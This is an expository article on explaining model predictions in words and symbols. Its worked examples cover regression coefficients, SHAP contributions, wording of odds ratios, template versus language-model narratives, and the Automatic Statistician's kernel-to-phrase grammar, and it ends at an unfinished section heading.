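# Explaining a Model's Function in Words and Symbols

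## What a text explanation of a model is

A text explanation is an account of a trained model, or of one of its outputs, in natural language or in symbols such as formulas and rules. "Each extra room adds £20,000 to the predicted price" is a text explanation of a house-price model. So is a list of if-then rules that reproduces a bank's credit decisions. Text explanations are part of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make models understandable to people, though the simplest models they cover come from ordinary statistics.

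### Functions and parameters

A model here is a function that takes in numbers and returns a number. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines it as any fixed function that produces a prediction from an input, given a set of parameters. The parameters are numbers inside the function that people set by fitting it to earlier data, which machine-learning researchers call training. Under this definition, Newton's law of gravity and a large machine-learning model are both functions with parameters, though they differ in size and form.

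The simplest useful case is a linear regression, which adds up weighted inputs. Here is an invented one that predicts a yearly salary in pounds:

$$\text{predicted salary} = 18{,}000 + 1{,}500 \times \text{years of study} + 900 \times \text{office plant}$$

"Office plant" is 1 if the employee owns one and 0 otherwise. The model has three parameters. For an employee with five years of study and a plant, it gives £18,000 + £7,500 + £900, or £26,400. Statisticians call the multipliers coefficients, and they usually choose the values that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and recorded salaries.

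A logistic regression predicts a probability, such as the probability that a salary reaches £30,000. It computes the same kind of sum, $z$, and then converts it to a value between 0 and 1 with the formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose $z$ is −2, plus 0.4 for each year of study, plus 0.3 for a plant. At five years of study, the plant raises the probability from 50% to about 57%. At ten years, the plant raises it from 88% to 91%. The coefficient is 0.3 in both cases, but its effect on the probability depends on the values of the other inputs, which matters when describing that effect in words.

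A neural network chains many small sums together. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple non-linear function (often one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and passes the result to the next layer. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, draw regressions and networks as the same sort of graph, with operations as nodes and weights on the connections between them. In a linear regression, the inputs connect straight to the output. Their example of a modest network, with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output, already has 336 connections. A single one of those weights generally has no meaning of its own that a reader could look up, as they could for the 1,500 in the salary formula, because what it does depends on the weights around it.

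### Sentences and symbols under one heading

Many later writers start from the definition that Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) give in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works. Under this definition, text explanations include methods that learn to generate sentences to help explain a model's results. They also include "every method generating symbols that represent the functioning of the model". The survey adds that these symbols may convey the algorithm's rationale through a "semantic mapping from model to symbols".

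The survey does not explain what a semantic mapping is, but the term plausibly means a rule that assigns a word, phrase or symbol to each part of the model and determines how these combine. For the salary model, the 18,000 becomes "start from £18,000", the 1,500 becomes "add £1,500 for each year of study", and the plus sign becomes "and then". Anyone who knows the rule can recover the formula from the text.

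In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and a second model, trained to imitate human players' explanations, explains the first model's strategy in words. Lipton warns that these explanations may not describe the first model's decisions faithfully, however plausible they sound. Text explanations therefore include both translations of a model into words or symbols and commentaries on it, and only tests against the model can show how accurate a commentary is.

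Text explanations also vary in form. Cambria, Malandri and colleagues (2023) list rules, program code, natural language and dialogue in *A survey on XAI and natural language explanations*. They found that most of the systems that produced natural language filled slots in a template. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) describes large language models as the other main way to produce it today.

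The 2019 scheme oddly lists "text" as one of six kinds of explanation, alongside "visual", "local", "by example", "by simplification" and "feature relevance". Text is a medium, while "local" describes how much of the model an explanation covers, so one sentence can be both a text explanation and a local one. The label "text" therefore doesn't specify what the explanation is about.

### Four things a text may explain

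There are at least four candidates, and the salary model supplies a sentence for each.

| What the text explains | A sentence of that kind |
|---|---|
| The whole function | The predicted salary starts at £18,000 and rises by £1,500 per year of study and by £900 with an office plant. |
| One output | The prediction for Tom is £26,400: £18,000 to start with, £7,500 for five years of study and £900 for his plant. |
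| The training | Fitting chose the three numbers that gave the smallest squared error on the records of 5,000 employees. |
| The world | Senior staff earn more, and they are likelier to have an office to put a plant in. |

Different disciplines use "explain" for different rows. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011), written for statisticians, defines explaining as causal explanation, so an explanatory model is one that tests a theory about the world. XAI researchers mostly mean explaining the function or one of its outputs. Gambhir and colleagues use two terms: "interpretability" concerns how a model works, and "explainability" concerns whether anyone can connect its workings to existing scientific knowledge. By their definition, Newton's law is as interpretable with a wrong gravitational constant as with the right one. Merry and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a complete and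 valid explanation of a model can be entirely wrong about the real world.

Readers can easily mistake a statement about the function for one about the world. The sentence "an office plant raises the predicted salary by £900" is true of the function by arithmetic, but a hurried reader who drops the word "predicted" will think that getting a plant raises pay. The coefficient only describes how salary and plants are associated in the data when the other inputs are held constant, and it can change when the list of inputs changes. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative for the same vaccine, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

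The plant comes from an experiment in Tešić and Hahn (2022), *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, in which 93 people advised a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group only considered nine factors, among them education, expensive haircuts and an office plant. A second group also learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group was told all this and also read one sentence per factor, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. The third group recommended the corresponding actions more strongly than either of the other groups. It did not rate the factors as better predictors of salary than the second group did, so the sentences seem to have shifted beliefs about causes in particular.

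The result also appeared in a second experiment with 271 people. In that experiment, a short note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations concern those correlations, lowered the recommendations to about the level of people who had seen no explanation. The effect in the first experiment was fairly small, and it did not appear for education or job sector, which people already regard as causes of pay. The explanations also described single outputs, not coefficients. Still, they accurately described the model as the experiment presented it, and they changed what people would do in the world.

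Professionals make the same mistake. *Prediction or causality?*, a review of observational medical research, found that 14 of 47 studies intended only for prediction interpreted their predictors causally, often suggesting that changing them would improve patients' prognosis. *Lost without a cause* describes a regression on 17 million people in which current smokers had a lower COVID-19 risk than people who had never smoked. Readers interpreted this causally even though the researchers had warned against it. Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for treating every coefficient in a regression as an effect. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* traces the term to a 2013 article by Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland. This is a fallacy partly because some inputs affect the outcome through other inputs. If study raises pay partly by getting people into better-paid sectors,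 the coefficient for study in a model that includes sector will understate its total effect on pay.

### Global and local explanations

The top two rows of the table correspond to the standard distinction between global and local explanations. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) defines a global explanation as one that covers the model and its logic as a whole, and a local explanation as one that covers an individual prediction. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use "local" a little more broadly, for explanations that cover a less complex region of the model's possible inputs.

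The distinction between global and local explanations hardly matters for a linear regression. The £900 for a plant is the same for every employee, so one global sentence covers every local case. The distinction does matter for the logistic model, where "a plant adds seven percentage points" is correct at five years of study but wrong at ten. In a neural network, the local explanation may change sharply with a small change in the input. Saliency maps, for example, mark the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, and Lipton notes that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. A common local method fits a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network near one input, and explains the surrogate instead. The explanation holds near that input but may not hold elsewhere.

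People tend to draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, gave 200 mostly lay readers four kinds of explanation of a disease-risk model. For each kind, readers judged one statement that could be answered from the explanation and one that could not. For example, a chart of each input's overall importance doesn't show whether raising an input would raise the predicted risk. The correct answer to the unanswerable statements was always "cannot infer", but even for the kind of explanation where readers did best, only 39% chose it.

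### Three levels of transparency

Some models supposedly need no explanation beyond themselves. The 2019 survey calls these models transparent and, building on Lipton, grades them on three levels.

Simulatability is the most demanding standard. A person must be able to hold the whole model in mind and, as Lipton puts it, work through every calculation in reasonable time. The salary formula meets this standard, but a list of thousands of rules does not, even if each rule is simple.

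Decomposability requires only that each input, parameter and calculation make sense on its own. A regression with 60 familiar inputs may meet this requirement, but one with three inputs does not if those inputs are obscure quantities that an earlier program computed.

Algorithmic transparency is harder to define because writers disagree about which algorithm they mean. Lipton meant the training algorithm. Mathematicians can prove that fitting a linear regression reaches a unique solution, but they can't guarantee this for deep networks. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define the term as understanding how the model gets from input to output, but illustrate it with the shape of the error surface, which concerns training. Among later surveys, *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses the term for the procedure that generates an output, while *On Interpretability of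 Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) uses it for the training process.

The disagreement affects the 2019 survey's scheme, which nests the levels so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. If "algorithmically transparent" refers to training, this nesting looks wrong. A network of two or three units is small enough to work through by hand, but its training is not guaranteed to reach a unique solution.

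### Do regressions need explaining?

A table in the 2019 survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues lists types of model, their levels of transparency, and whether they need further analysis after training. The entry for linear and logistic regression is "Not needed", and the entry for neural networks is "Needed". Many readers will conclude only that people can understand regressions without further explanation but can't understand neural networks that way.

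The survey's text adds two qualifications. Regressions may need additional explanation, mainly visual, when the audience is not expert, and a regression must be limited in size and use understandable variables to remain simulatable and decomposable. The table's row for regression also includes models whose variables and interactions are too complex to analyze without mathematical tools, yet the entry at the end of that row is still "Not needed".

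The text seems to work better. Xuan and colleagues also showed their readers the models, either a logistic regression as an equation with a table of its seven coefficients or a small decision tree. Only half of the answers to the question that could be answered from the model were correct, compared with the third expected from guessing among the three options. Wording also matters. The survey cites a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly 10% of the time from probabilities and 46% of the time from natural frequencies, which are counts such as "8 in every 100". Lipton argued that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Merry and colleagues compared a regression with five inputs, which people can grasp as five factors adding up, to one with 10,000, where "they all add up" is still true but tells the reader almost nothing.

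Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, conclude that simple models should be explained in the same way as complex ones. That probably goes too far for a formula with three terms. But the survey's own definition of explainability begins with "given a certain audience", so a column that reads "Not needed" for every audience and every size cannot be right. For a reader at ease with algebra, the coefficients of a regression are already a complete and exact text explanation, whether there are three of them or 10,000. As the list grows, though, that reader no longer has a version short enough to take in, and other readers never had one. The question is when a short text can convey what a model computes.

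## Turning a regression model into sentences

Natural language generation (NLG) automatically produces readable text from data or from a formal representation such as an equation. Many NLG systems follow a pipeline that Ehud Reiter and Robert Dale published in 2000. The program chooses the content, puts it in order, chooses words, merges short sentences into longer ones and produces grammatical text. *Towards Harnessing Natural Language Generation to Explain Black-box Models* (Mariotti, Alonso and Gatt, 2020) mentions a web service, ExpliClas, that explains classifiers this way.

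A regression with a few terms is about the easiest input such a program can get, because each number already has a meaning. The program still faces choices at every stage, and some of them change what a reader will believe about the model. Here is an invented model of house prices:

$$\text{predicted price (£ thousands)} = 50 + 1.2 \times \text{area in m}^2 - 0.8 \times \text{age in years} + 30 \times \text{garden}$$

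"Garden" is 1 if the home has one and 0 otherwise.

### The global text

A global explanation needs all four numbers, or readers can't recover the function. The program can store them as four messages, one for the starting amount and one for each input. Since the order of terms doesn't affect a sum, the formula doesn't determine the order of the sentences. Putting the messages for the two inputs that raise the price side by side lets the program merge them.

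Choosing words means finding a verb for each sign. Nobody writes that the price "increases by −0.8 thousand pounds" per year, so the minus sign becomes "falls", and 0.8 thousand becomes £800. "A garden is worth £30,000" would be a poor choice, because it describes the market and not the prediction. At this point the program has four stiff sentences that all begin with "The predicted price". Merging them, and then adding pronouns, plurals and punctuation, gives:

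> The predicted price starts at £50,000. It rises by £1,200 for each square metre of floor area and by £30,000 if the home has a garden, and it falls by £800 for each year of the home's age.

This is exact, and a reader can price any home with it. Its first sentence, however, describes a brand-new home with no floor area. A program can avoid this by starting from a home that someone could live in:

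> A 30-year-old home of 80 m² without a garden has a predicted price of £122,000. Each extra square metre adds £1,200, each extra year takes off £800, and a garden adds £30,000.

Both texts describe the same function, since 50 + 96 − 24 = 122.

### One home against the average

The model predicts a price of £184,000 for a 100 m², 20-year-old home with a garden. Homes in the data have an average area of 80 m² and an average age of 30 years, and half have gardens, so the average prediction is £137,000. Each input contributes its coefficient times its difference from the average to the £47,000 gap. In thousands of pounds, the contributions are 1.2 × 20 = 24 for area, −0.8 × −10 = 8 for age and 30 × 0.5 = 15 for the garden.

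> This home's predicted price is £184,000, which is £47,000 above the average. Its floor area accounts for £24,000 of the gap (100 m² against 80 m²), its garden for £15,000 (half of homes have one) and its age for £8,000 (20 years against 30).

These three amounts are also the home's SHAP values, if the calculation treats the inputs as independent. SHAP is the most widely used method for dividing one prediction among the inputs. It averages how much adding an input changes the prediction, over all combinations of the other inputs. In a plain sum, that change is the same for every combination, so the average equals the amount above. Turning a much larger model's SHAP values into sentences therefore involves the same choices as in this example.

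One choice is how to order the sentences by importance. The garden has the largest coefficient, but floor area did more to raise this home's price. If a program sorts its sentences by coefficient, their order depends partly on the units. If the same model used square feet for area, the coefficient of 1.2 would shrink to about 0.11, well below the 0.8 for age, but floor area would still contribute £24,000.

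Sorting by contribution is better, but contributions depend on the reference case:

| Input | Against the average home (£137,000) | Against an 80 m², 30-year-old home with no garden (£122,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | +£24,000 | +£24,000 |
| Garden | +£15,000 | +£30,000 |
| Age | +£8,000 | +£8,000 |
| Total | +£47,000 | +£62,000 |

With the gardenless home as the reference, the garden moves to the top. With the average home, the garden figure is £15,000, which seems to contradict the £30,000 in the global text. The figure is halved because the average home has half a garden, which is valid arithmetic but reads oddly in a sentence. The reference case belongs in the text because people tend to explain by contrast, as Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) conclude from work in philosophy and psychology in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*. Mariotti and colleagues include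 the reference case in an imagined dialogue, where a rejected loan applicant learns that an average user has a 60% risk of default and that low funds and unemployment raise the applicant's own risk to 80%.

Rounded figures may not add up. To the nearest £5,000, the contributions become £25,000, £15,000 and £10,000, which total £50,000, but the £47,000 gap they should add up to becomes £45,000. Rounding causes larger errors in the global text, because readers multiply the rounded figure. For example, "about £1,000 per square metre" makes the prediction for a 100 m² home £20,000 too low.

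Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also want explanations to include only the most relevant facts, which for this home would probably mean leaving out its age. To measure how much a text still explains after such a cut, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, propose coverage, the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that belongs to the inputs the text mentions. Without age, coverage here is 39 out of 47, or 83%. A program has to recompute this for each home, though. If the same home were 90 years old, age would take £48,000 off, and the prediction would be £9,000 below average. A text that mentioned only size and garden would then give only reasons for a high price, even though the predicted price was below average.

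### Holding the others fixed

"A garden adds £30,000" omits the condition that the homes being compared are the same size and age, which statisticians usually express as "holding the other inputs fixed". The condition matters when inputs are correlated, as they nearly always are. Suppose homes with gardens average 95 m², homes without average 65 m², and the two groups have the same average age. Homes with gardens then have predicted prices £66,000 higher on average, £30,000 for the garden and £36,000 for the extra floor area. An accurate description of the coefficient is that, of two homes of the same size and age, the one with a garden has a predicted price £30,000 higher. This is also easier to follow than the statisticians' phrase because it describes two homes that a reader can imagine.

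When the correlation is strong, the data may contain few such pairs. If hardly any home under 50 m² has a garden, the £30,000 that the model adds for a small flat's garden comes mostly from the model's form, which gives a garden the same effect at every size. The program could include this in its text, but it would need the data as well as the formula to detect it.

A coefficient isn't advice, even when it is carefully worded. An owner who reads that each extra square metre adds £1,200 might plan a 20 m² extension. If the extension takes up the whole garden, the prediction falls by £6,000, because the owner has changed two inputs and the sentence described a change in only one. As with the office plant, the coefficient may also not match the effect on the actual sale price, because the neighbourhood, which is missing from the formula, could affect both the size of homes and what buyers pay.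 The safest sentences keep the word "predicted" next to every amount and compare two homes instead of describing a change to one.

*Dementia Through Different Eyes* (2025) defends a cautious causal reading of logistic coefficients, arguing that they can "roughly approximate causal effects" when the regression includes the relevant confounders (variables that influence both an input and the outcome). A program can't determine from the formula alone whether the regression includes them, because that depends on what influences the inputs and the outcome in the world.

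### Wording odds

In a logistic regression, a feature's effect on the probability depends on the starting probability, so the sentence can't give one fixed amount. Suppose a model predicts the risk that a home is still unsold after a year, and the coefficient for the home's age in years is 0.07. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 5% risk is odds of 1 to 19. The sum inside a logistic regression is the logarithm of the odds. Each extra year of age adds 0.07 to that sum, which multiplies the odds by $e^{0.07}$, or about 1.07. That raises a 5% risk to 5.3% and a 50% risk to 51.7%.

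"Each extra year multiplies the odds by 1.07" is true of every home, but few readers think in odds. "Each extra year raises the risk by 7%" is familiar and roughly right for small risks, but it would turn a 50% risk into 53.5%. Saying that an extra year raises a 5% risk to 5.3% and a 50% risk to 51.7% is clear and correct, but covers only two points on a curve. Longer periods are harder to describe because the yearly factors multiply. Ten extra years double the odds, which raises a 5% risk to 9.6% and a 50% risk to 67%.

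*Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) shows how to put a regression coefficient into words properly. Its regression predicts whether a language model answers a financial question correctly, and the coefficient for each additional reasoning step is 0.332. The paper reports this as a 39% increase in the odds of a correct answer, with all other variables held constant, and warns that the probability doesn't change by a fixed amount.

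Misread odds ratios are easy to find in other papers. An odds ratio is the odds in one condition divided by the odds in another. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a guide to regression for ordered ratings, turns an odds ratio of 0.303 into "70% less likely", but 70% is the fall in the odds, not in the probability. If the probability in the comparison condition is 50%, this ratio lowers it to 23%, a fall of 53%. If it is 90%, the fall is only 19%. *Dementia Through Different Eyes* models how a language model assigns the labels "Dementia" and "Healthy", and reports a coefficient of 2.16 for disfluent speech, an odds ratio of 8.67. The paper concludes that "Dementia" is about nine times likelier than "Healthy", but the ratio compares the odds of "Dementia" with and without disfluencies. If the probability of "Dementia" is 5% without them, it is 31% with them, so "Healthy" is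 still the likelier label.

A template can also misdescribe the constant term. *A New Look at the Odds Ratio in Logistic Regression* (2025) points out that exponentiating the constant gives odds, while exponentiating any other coefficient gives an odds ratio. The template therefore needs a separate sentence for the constant.

An odds ratio is hard to put into words partly because it leaves out the base rate, the probability before anyone looks at the input. In an example from Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, a fever roughly doubles a patient's odds of having flu. That raises the probability from 1% to 2% when flu is rare, but from 50% to 67% when half of all patients have it. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest presenting the base rate and the evidence separately, which fits the mathematics, since the two add up on the logarithmic scale. They also cite psychological research in which people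 handled log odds fairly naturally. But some of the ten machine-learning practitioners they interviewed struggled with base rates, so separate sentences may not be enough.

### One interaction term

The house model gives a garden the same effect in every home. An interaction term drops this assumption by multiplying two inputs together:

$$\text{predicted price} = 50 + 1.2 \times \text{area} - 0.8 \times \text{age} - 10 \times \text{garden} + 0.5 \times \text{area} \times \text{garden}$$

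A garden still adds £30,000 to an 80 m² home, since −10 + 0.5 × 80 = 30. Yet its own coefficient is now negative. A program that words coefficients one at a time would report that a garden takes £10,000 off, which is true only of a home with no floor area. The sentence about area is wrong as well, because £1,200 per square metre now applies only to homes without gardens. A correct text has to bring the two inputs together:

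> Each square metre adds £1,200 in a home without a garden and £1,700 in a home with one. A garden adds £30,000 to an 80 m² home, and £500 more for each square metre above that.

Only the sentence about age survives unchanged.

In the local text, the problem is how to report an amount that depends on two features together. The 100 m² home now has a predicted price of £194,000, which is £72,000 more than the reference home (80 m², 30 years old, no garden). Extra area alone accounts for £24,000, the garden alone for £30,000 and age for £8,000. The remaining £10,000 appears only when the home has both the extra area and the garden. SHAP splits it equally between them, giving £29,000 for area and £35,000 for the garden. This keeps the text to three items, but a reader can no longer find the area or garden amount by changing one input of the reference home. Listing the £10,000 as a fourth item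 is more transparent but harder to phrase.

In a logistic regression, the exponential of an interaction coefficient is a ratio of two odds ratios, which is very hard to understand. *Modelling higher education dropouts using sparse and interpretable post-clustering logistic regression* (2025) includes interaction terms so that effects can differ between clusters of students. To make these effects easier to read, it calculates a separate odds ratio for each cluster. This takes more sentences, but each has a form that readers may already know.

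### Accurate lists and readable stories

The texts so far are close to lists. In *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI*, Reiter (2019) argues that good explanations need more and sets out four challenges. One is evaluation, specifically whether developers can find out if an explanation works by asking people to read and rate it, or whether they need to run tests on readers.

Vague language is another difficulty. People tend to think in qualitative terms, so "a large home" is easier to take in than "100 m²", but the program may use "large" for sizes that the reader wouldn't. Explanations can also be hard to follow when the model uses unfamiliar inputs. Reiter describes an ecology professor who struggled with explanations from a leaf classifier because it relied on features he didn't normally use to classify leaves.

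The challenge of data quality is that a text can leave out the model's limits. A cancer model fitted only to Americans may be much less accurate for a resident of Delhi who grew up malnourished, and Reiter thinks the explanation should mention this. Similarly, if the house model's data covered only homes between 40 and 150 m², the model would still produce a price for a 400 m² farmhouse, and a template would describe that price like any other.

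Narrative is the hardest of the four because it conflicts with accuracy. Reiter's example is John, a 67-year-old who has smoked a pack a day for 50 years. An online calculator gives him a 6% chance of developing lung cancer within six years. According to Reiter, the most accurate explanation lists all of John's data, including his race, education and family history, and then gives the 6%. But he expects people to understand a story better: John has smoked heavily for 50 years, so he may develop lung cancer even though it doesn't run in his family.

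Reiter draws here on 2017 work by Or Biran and Kathleen McKeown. By his account, they identify the inputs that raise or lower the prediction and focus on a few key ones. They also studied whether such explanations improved financial decisions by making the predictions easier to scrutinize. Reiter adds the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that doctors have been reluctant to use regression models for diagnosis, even when the models worked well. Doctors are apparently uncomfortable with reasoning that weighs many features at once.

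Reiter concedes that the story is less accurate, since the model doesn't treat any single fact as good or bad. That is true of the formula alone, but once a text names a reference case, each contribution has a definite sign, and "even though" can be accurate. The story's main drawback is that it leaves out information, including John's 6% and his age, which is probably one of the larger contributions. For the house, the equivalent would be "This home is large and has a garden, so its predicted price is well above average." A reader can't work out the £184,000 from that, or tell whether size or garden mattered more. With only three inputs, a text can easily include both the story and the list, since the list adds just one sentence.

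*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* goes further than Reiter and turns the preference for stories into rules and scores. One rule requires explicit cause and effect, and the matching score depends on how often phrases such as "due to" and "as a result" appear. A list of contributions without such phrases gets no score because the formula divides by zero. Causal words are legitimate when they describe the calculation, since floor area does cause the model to output a higher price. But "due to its garden" could refer to either the prediction or the market, so a generator that follows this rule will undermine the careful wording of coefficients.

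Another score measures how much less predictable a text becomes to a language model when its sentences are shuffled. For one credit decision, shuffling raised the unpredictability of a narrative by 52% and of a list by 40%. The score rewards text whose order matters, but SHAP values are terms in a sum, not steps in time. The narrative presents them as steps: the model "starts by looking at" the loan amount, and then the applicant's age pulls the assessment back. But the narrative was clearer than the list about what the signs meant. The list gave the loan amount a contribution of +0.13 under a prediction of good credit, and only the narrative made clear that the plus sign pointed towards bad credit.

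### Templates and language models

If the code is right, a template such as "Its [input] accounts for £[amount] of the gap" can't misstate a number or reverse a sign, and it gives the same text every time. It is also repetitive. The alternative is to give a large language model the coefficients or SHAP values and ask for an explanation. (Generators trained on explanations that people wrote are a separate approach.)

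In an early study, Feldhus and colleagues compared templates with GPT-3.5 for describing the scores given to words in film reviews and news articles. Ten participants with a background in computational linguistics found the GPT-3.5 text easier to understand, rating it 5.9 out of 7 on average for the film reviews, against 4.7 for the templates. But in one explanation, GPT-3.5 changed "good premise" to "bad premise".

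*How good is my story?* (2024) introduced a way to count such errors. A second language model extracts from the text each input's value, the direction of its effect and its rank, and a program compares these with the original table. Later evaluations use this method. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) applied it to texts that five language models wrote for people with unfavourable predictions about credit, jobs or education. Each text had to explain the three inputs with the largest SHAP values.

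| Language model | Values correct | Directions correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

The better models make few errors, and none of the five was among the strongest available by late 2026. But the errors follow a pattern. In 86% of the cases where a language model got the direction of an input's effect wrong, it presented an input that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements plausible falsehoods. In data on Saudi employees, for example, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, which presumably goes against the intuition that more experience is better. GPT-4o mini reversed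 this effect in 37 of 39 cases. An explanation would have been most useful in cases like these, since a reader could have guessed the intuitive effects.

Some of the falsehoods come from what the prompt left out. For a third of the students in the study, all three listed inputs pointed towards passing, but the decision was to assign remedial classes. This may be because the decision threshold was low, at a 10% risk of failing, or because of inputs outside the top three. Two of the models generated made-up reasons instead, and one produced output telling students with no failed classes that they had "faced challenges in the past".

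The prompt also compared each person with the average among accepted applicants, while SHAP values normally measure the distance from an average over all the data. In the house example, this would be like explaining the £24,000 for floor area by comparing the home only with recently sold homes. Every number in such an explanation can be correct even though the comparison uses a different average from the contribution.

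Checking and rewriting removes most of the errors that the round trip can detect. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) started with 100 texts from a DeepSeek model, the worst of four batches, and found errors in 31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then revised the texts using automatic error reports, and after two revisions only three still had reported errors. Adding a reviewer that looked for awkward transitions lowered the share of correct ranks from about 90% to 86%, partly because the reviewer suggested grouping similar inputs together, or even reversing an effect to match common sense. Texts about eight inputs had more errors than texts about four, both before and after revision.

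Fluency may not help much with prediction either. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested explanations of how three small language models answered questions about a passage. A template quoted the sentence that had most influenced the answer, and GPT-4o mini rewrote the same evidence more fluently. GPT-5 mini then predicted the small model's answer to another question about the passage. The template raised GPT-5 mini's rate of exact matches by 10 to 17 percentage points, and the rewritten version raised it by about two. GPT-4o mini had to be concise, so it may have dropped wording that GPT-5 mini needed. People might benefit more from fluent text than GPT-5 mini did.

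Language models can also vary from run to run, whereas a template always produces the same output from the same input. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, each statistics question 100 times. On hard questions in a category that includes linear and logistic regression, it succeeded in about half of the runs. These tasks involved writing code and analysing data, so they were harder than putting finished coefficients into words.

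For the house model, a template is the better tool, perhaps with a language model to smooth the wording and a program to check the numbers afterwards. But someone has to write a template for every form the model might take. The template for "A garden adds £30,000" has no slot for floor area, so the sentence is false if the model includes an interaction between garden and floor area.

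## A grammar that translates regression models into phrases

A program doesn't need a new template for every form of model if it has a phrase for each of the models' building blocks and rules for joining the phrases. Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models*, built such a program for data recorded over time. It searches for a regression model that fits the data, then writes an illustrated report about the model in English. The wider project is called the Automatic Statistician. This early version is probably the clearest case of a semantic mapping from model to words, because the core of the mapping fits in a six-row table.

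### Kernels

A linear regression with one input can only fit a straight line, by adjusting its slope and height. Lloyd and colleagues wanted models that could also follow cycles and bends, so they used Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which a function's values at any finite list of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Before fitting, a huge range of curves is possible. Fitting makes the curves that pass near the data more probable, and the model's prediction is the average of all the curves, weighted by probability.

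Which curves are probable to begin with depends on the kernel, a formula for the covariance between the function's values at two inputs, $x$ and $x'$. The squared exponential kernel, for example, is

$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is a parameter called the lengthscale. With a lengthscale of 20 years, values 20 years apart have a correlation of 0.61, and values 60 years apart have a correlation of 0.01. The curve therefore changes gradually, and its distant past is no guide to its present.

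The program has five base kernels and one extra factor for changes at a particular date. Each has a wording as a noun, as a modifier or as both:

| Building block | As a noun | As a modifier |
|---|---|---|
| White noise (WN) | uncorrelated noise | |
| Constant (C) | constant | |
| Squared exponential (SE) | smooth function | whose shape changes smoothly |
| Periodic (PER) | periodic function | modulated by a periodic function |
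| Linear (LIN) | linear function | with linearly varying amplitude |
| Changepoint factor (σ) | | which applies until / from [date] |

Kernels combine by addition and multiplication. A third operation, the changepoint, switches from one kernel to another: $\text{CP}(k_1,k_2) = k_1 \times \sigma + k_2 \times \bar\sigma$. Here $\sigma$ drops from 1 to 0 around the changepoint, and $\bar\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1.

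The search for a model starts from white noise. In each round, the program tries adding, multiplying or swapping kernels, tunes the parameters of every candidate, and keeps the one with the best score. The score rewards fit to the data and penalizes each extra parameter.

### From an expression to three phrases

Lloyd and colleagues demonstrate the translation on the expression

$$\text{SE} \times (\text{WN} \times \text{LIN} + \text{CP}(\text{C}, \text{PER}))$$

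Putting this into words from left to right would be awkward, because the SE outside the bracket acts on everything inside it. The program therefore multiplies out the bracket, as in school algebra, and replaces the changepoint with its definition:

$$\text{SE} \times \text{WN} \times \text{LIN} \;+\; \text{SE} \times \text{C} \times \sigma \;+\; \text{SE} \times \text{PER} \times \bar\sigma$$

Next it simplifies each product. White noise has no correlation between different dates, so there is nothing for the SE to weaken, and the SE drops out of the first product. Multiplying by a constant only rescales a kernel, so the C drops out of the second:

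$$\text{WN} \times \text{LIN} \;+\; \text{SE} \times \sigma \;+\; \text{SE} \times \text{PER} \times \bar\sigma$$

Each product now becomes one noun phrase. One kernel supplies the noun and the others supply modifiers. PER always supplies the noun if it is present. Otherwise the noun comes from WN, SE or C, and from LIN only if none of these is there. With invented numbers in the slots, the result is:

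> - Uncorrelated noise with linearly increasing amplitude.
> - A smooth function with a lengthscale of 20 years, which applies until 1700.
> - An approximately periodic function with a period of 11 years, which applies from 1700.

Two of the wordings refine those in the table. The table alone would describe SE × PER as "a periodic function whose shape changes smoothly". "Approximately periodic" is shorter and means the same, because the SE removes the correlation between distant cycles, so neighbouring cycles look alike but cycles far apart may not. The program uses "increasing" instead of "varying" when it can determine the direction.

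The choice of noun affects readability. PER × LIN could also be described as "a linear function modulated by a periodic function", which is equally correct but harder to picture than a periodic function with growing swings. Lloyd and colleagues used their own judgement to rank the possible nouns, and suggest that a later system could learn such choices from expert statisticians.

### The airline and solar reports

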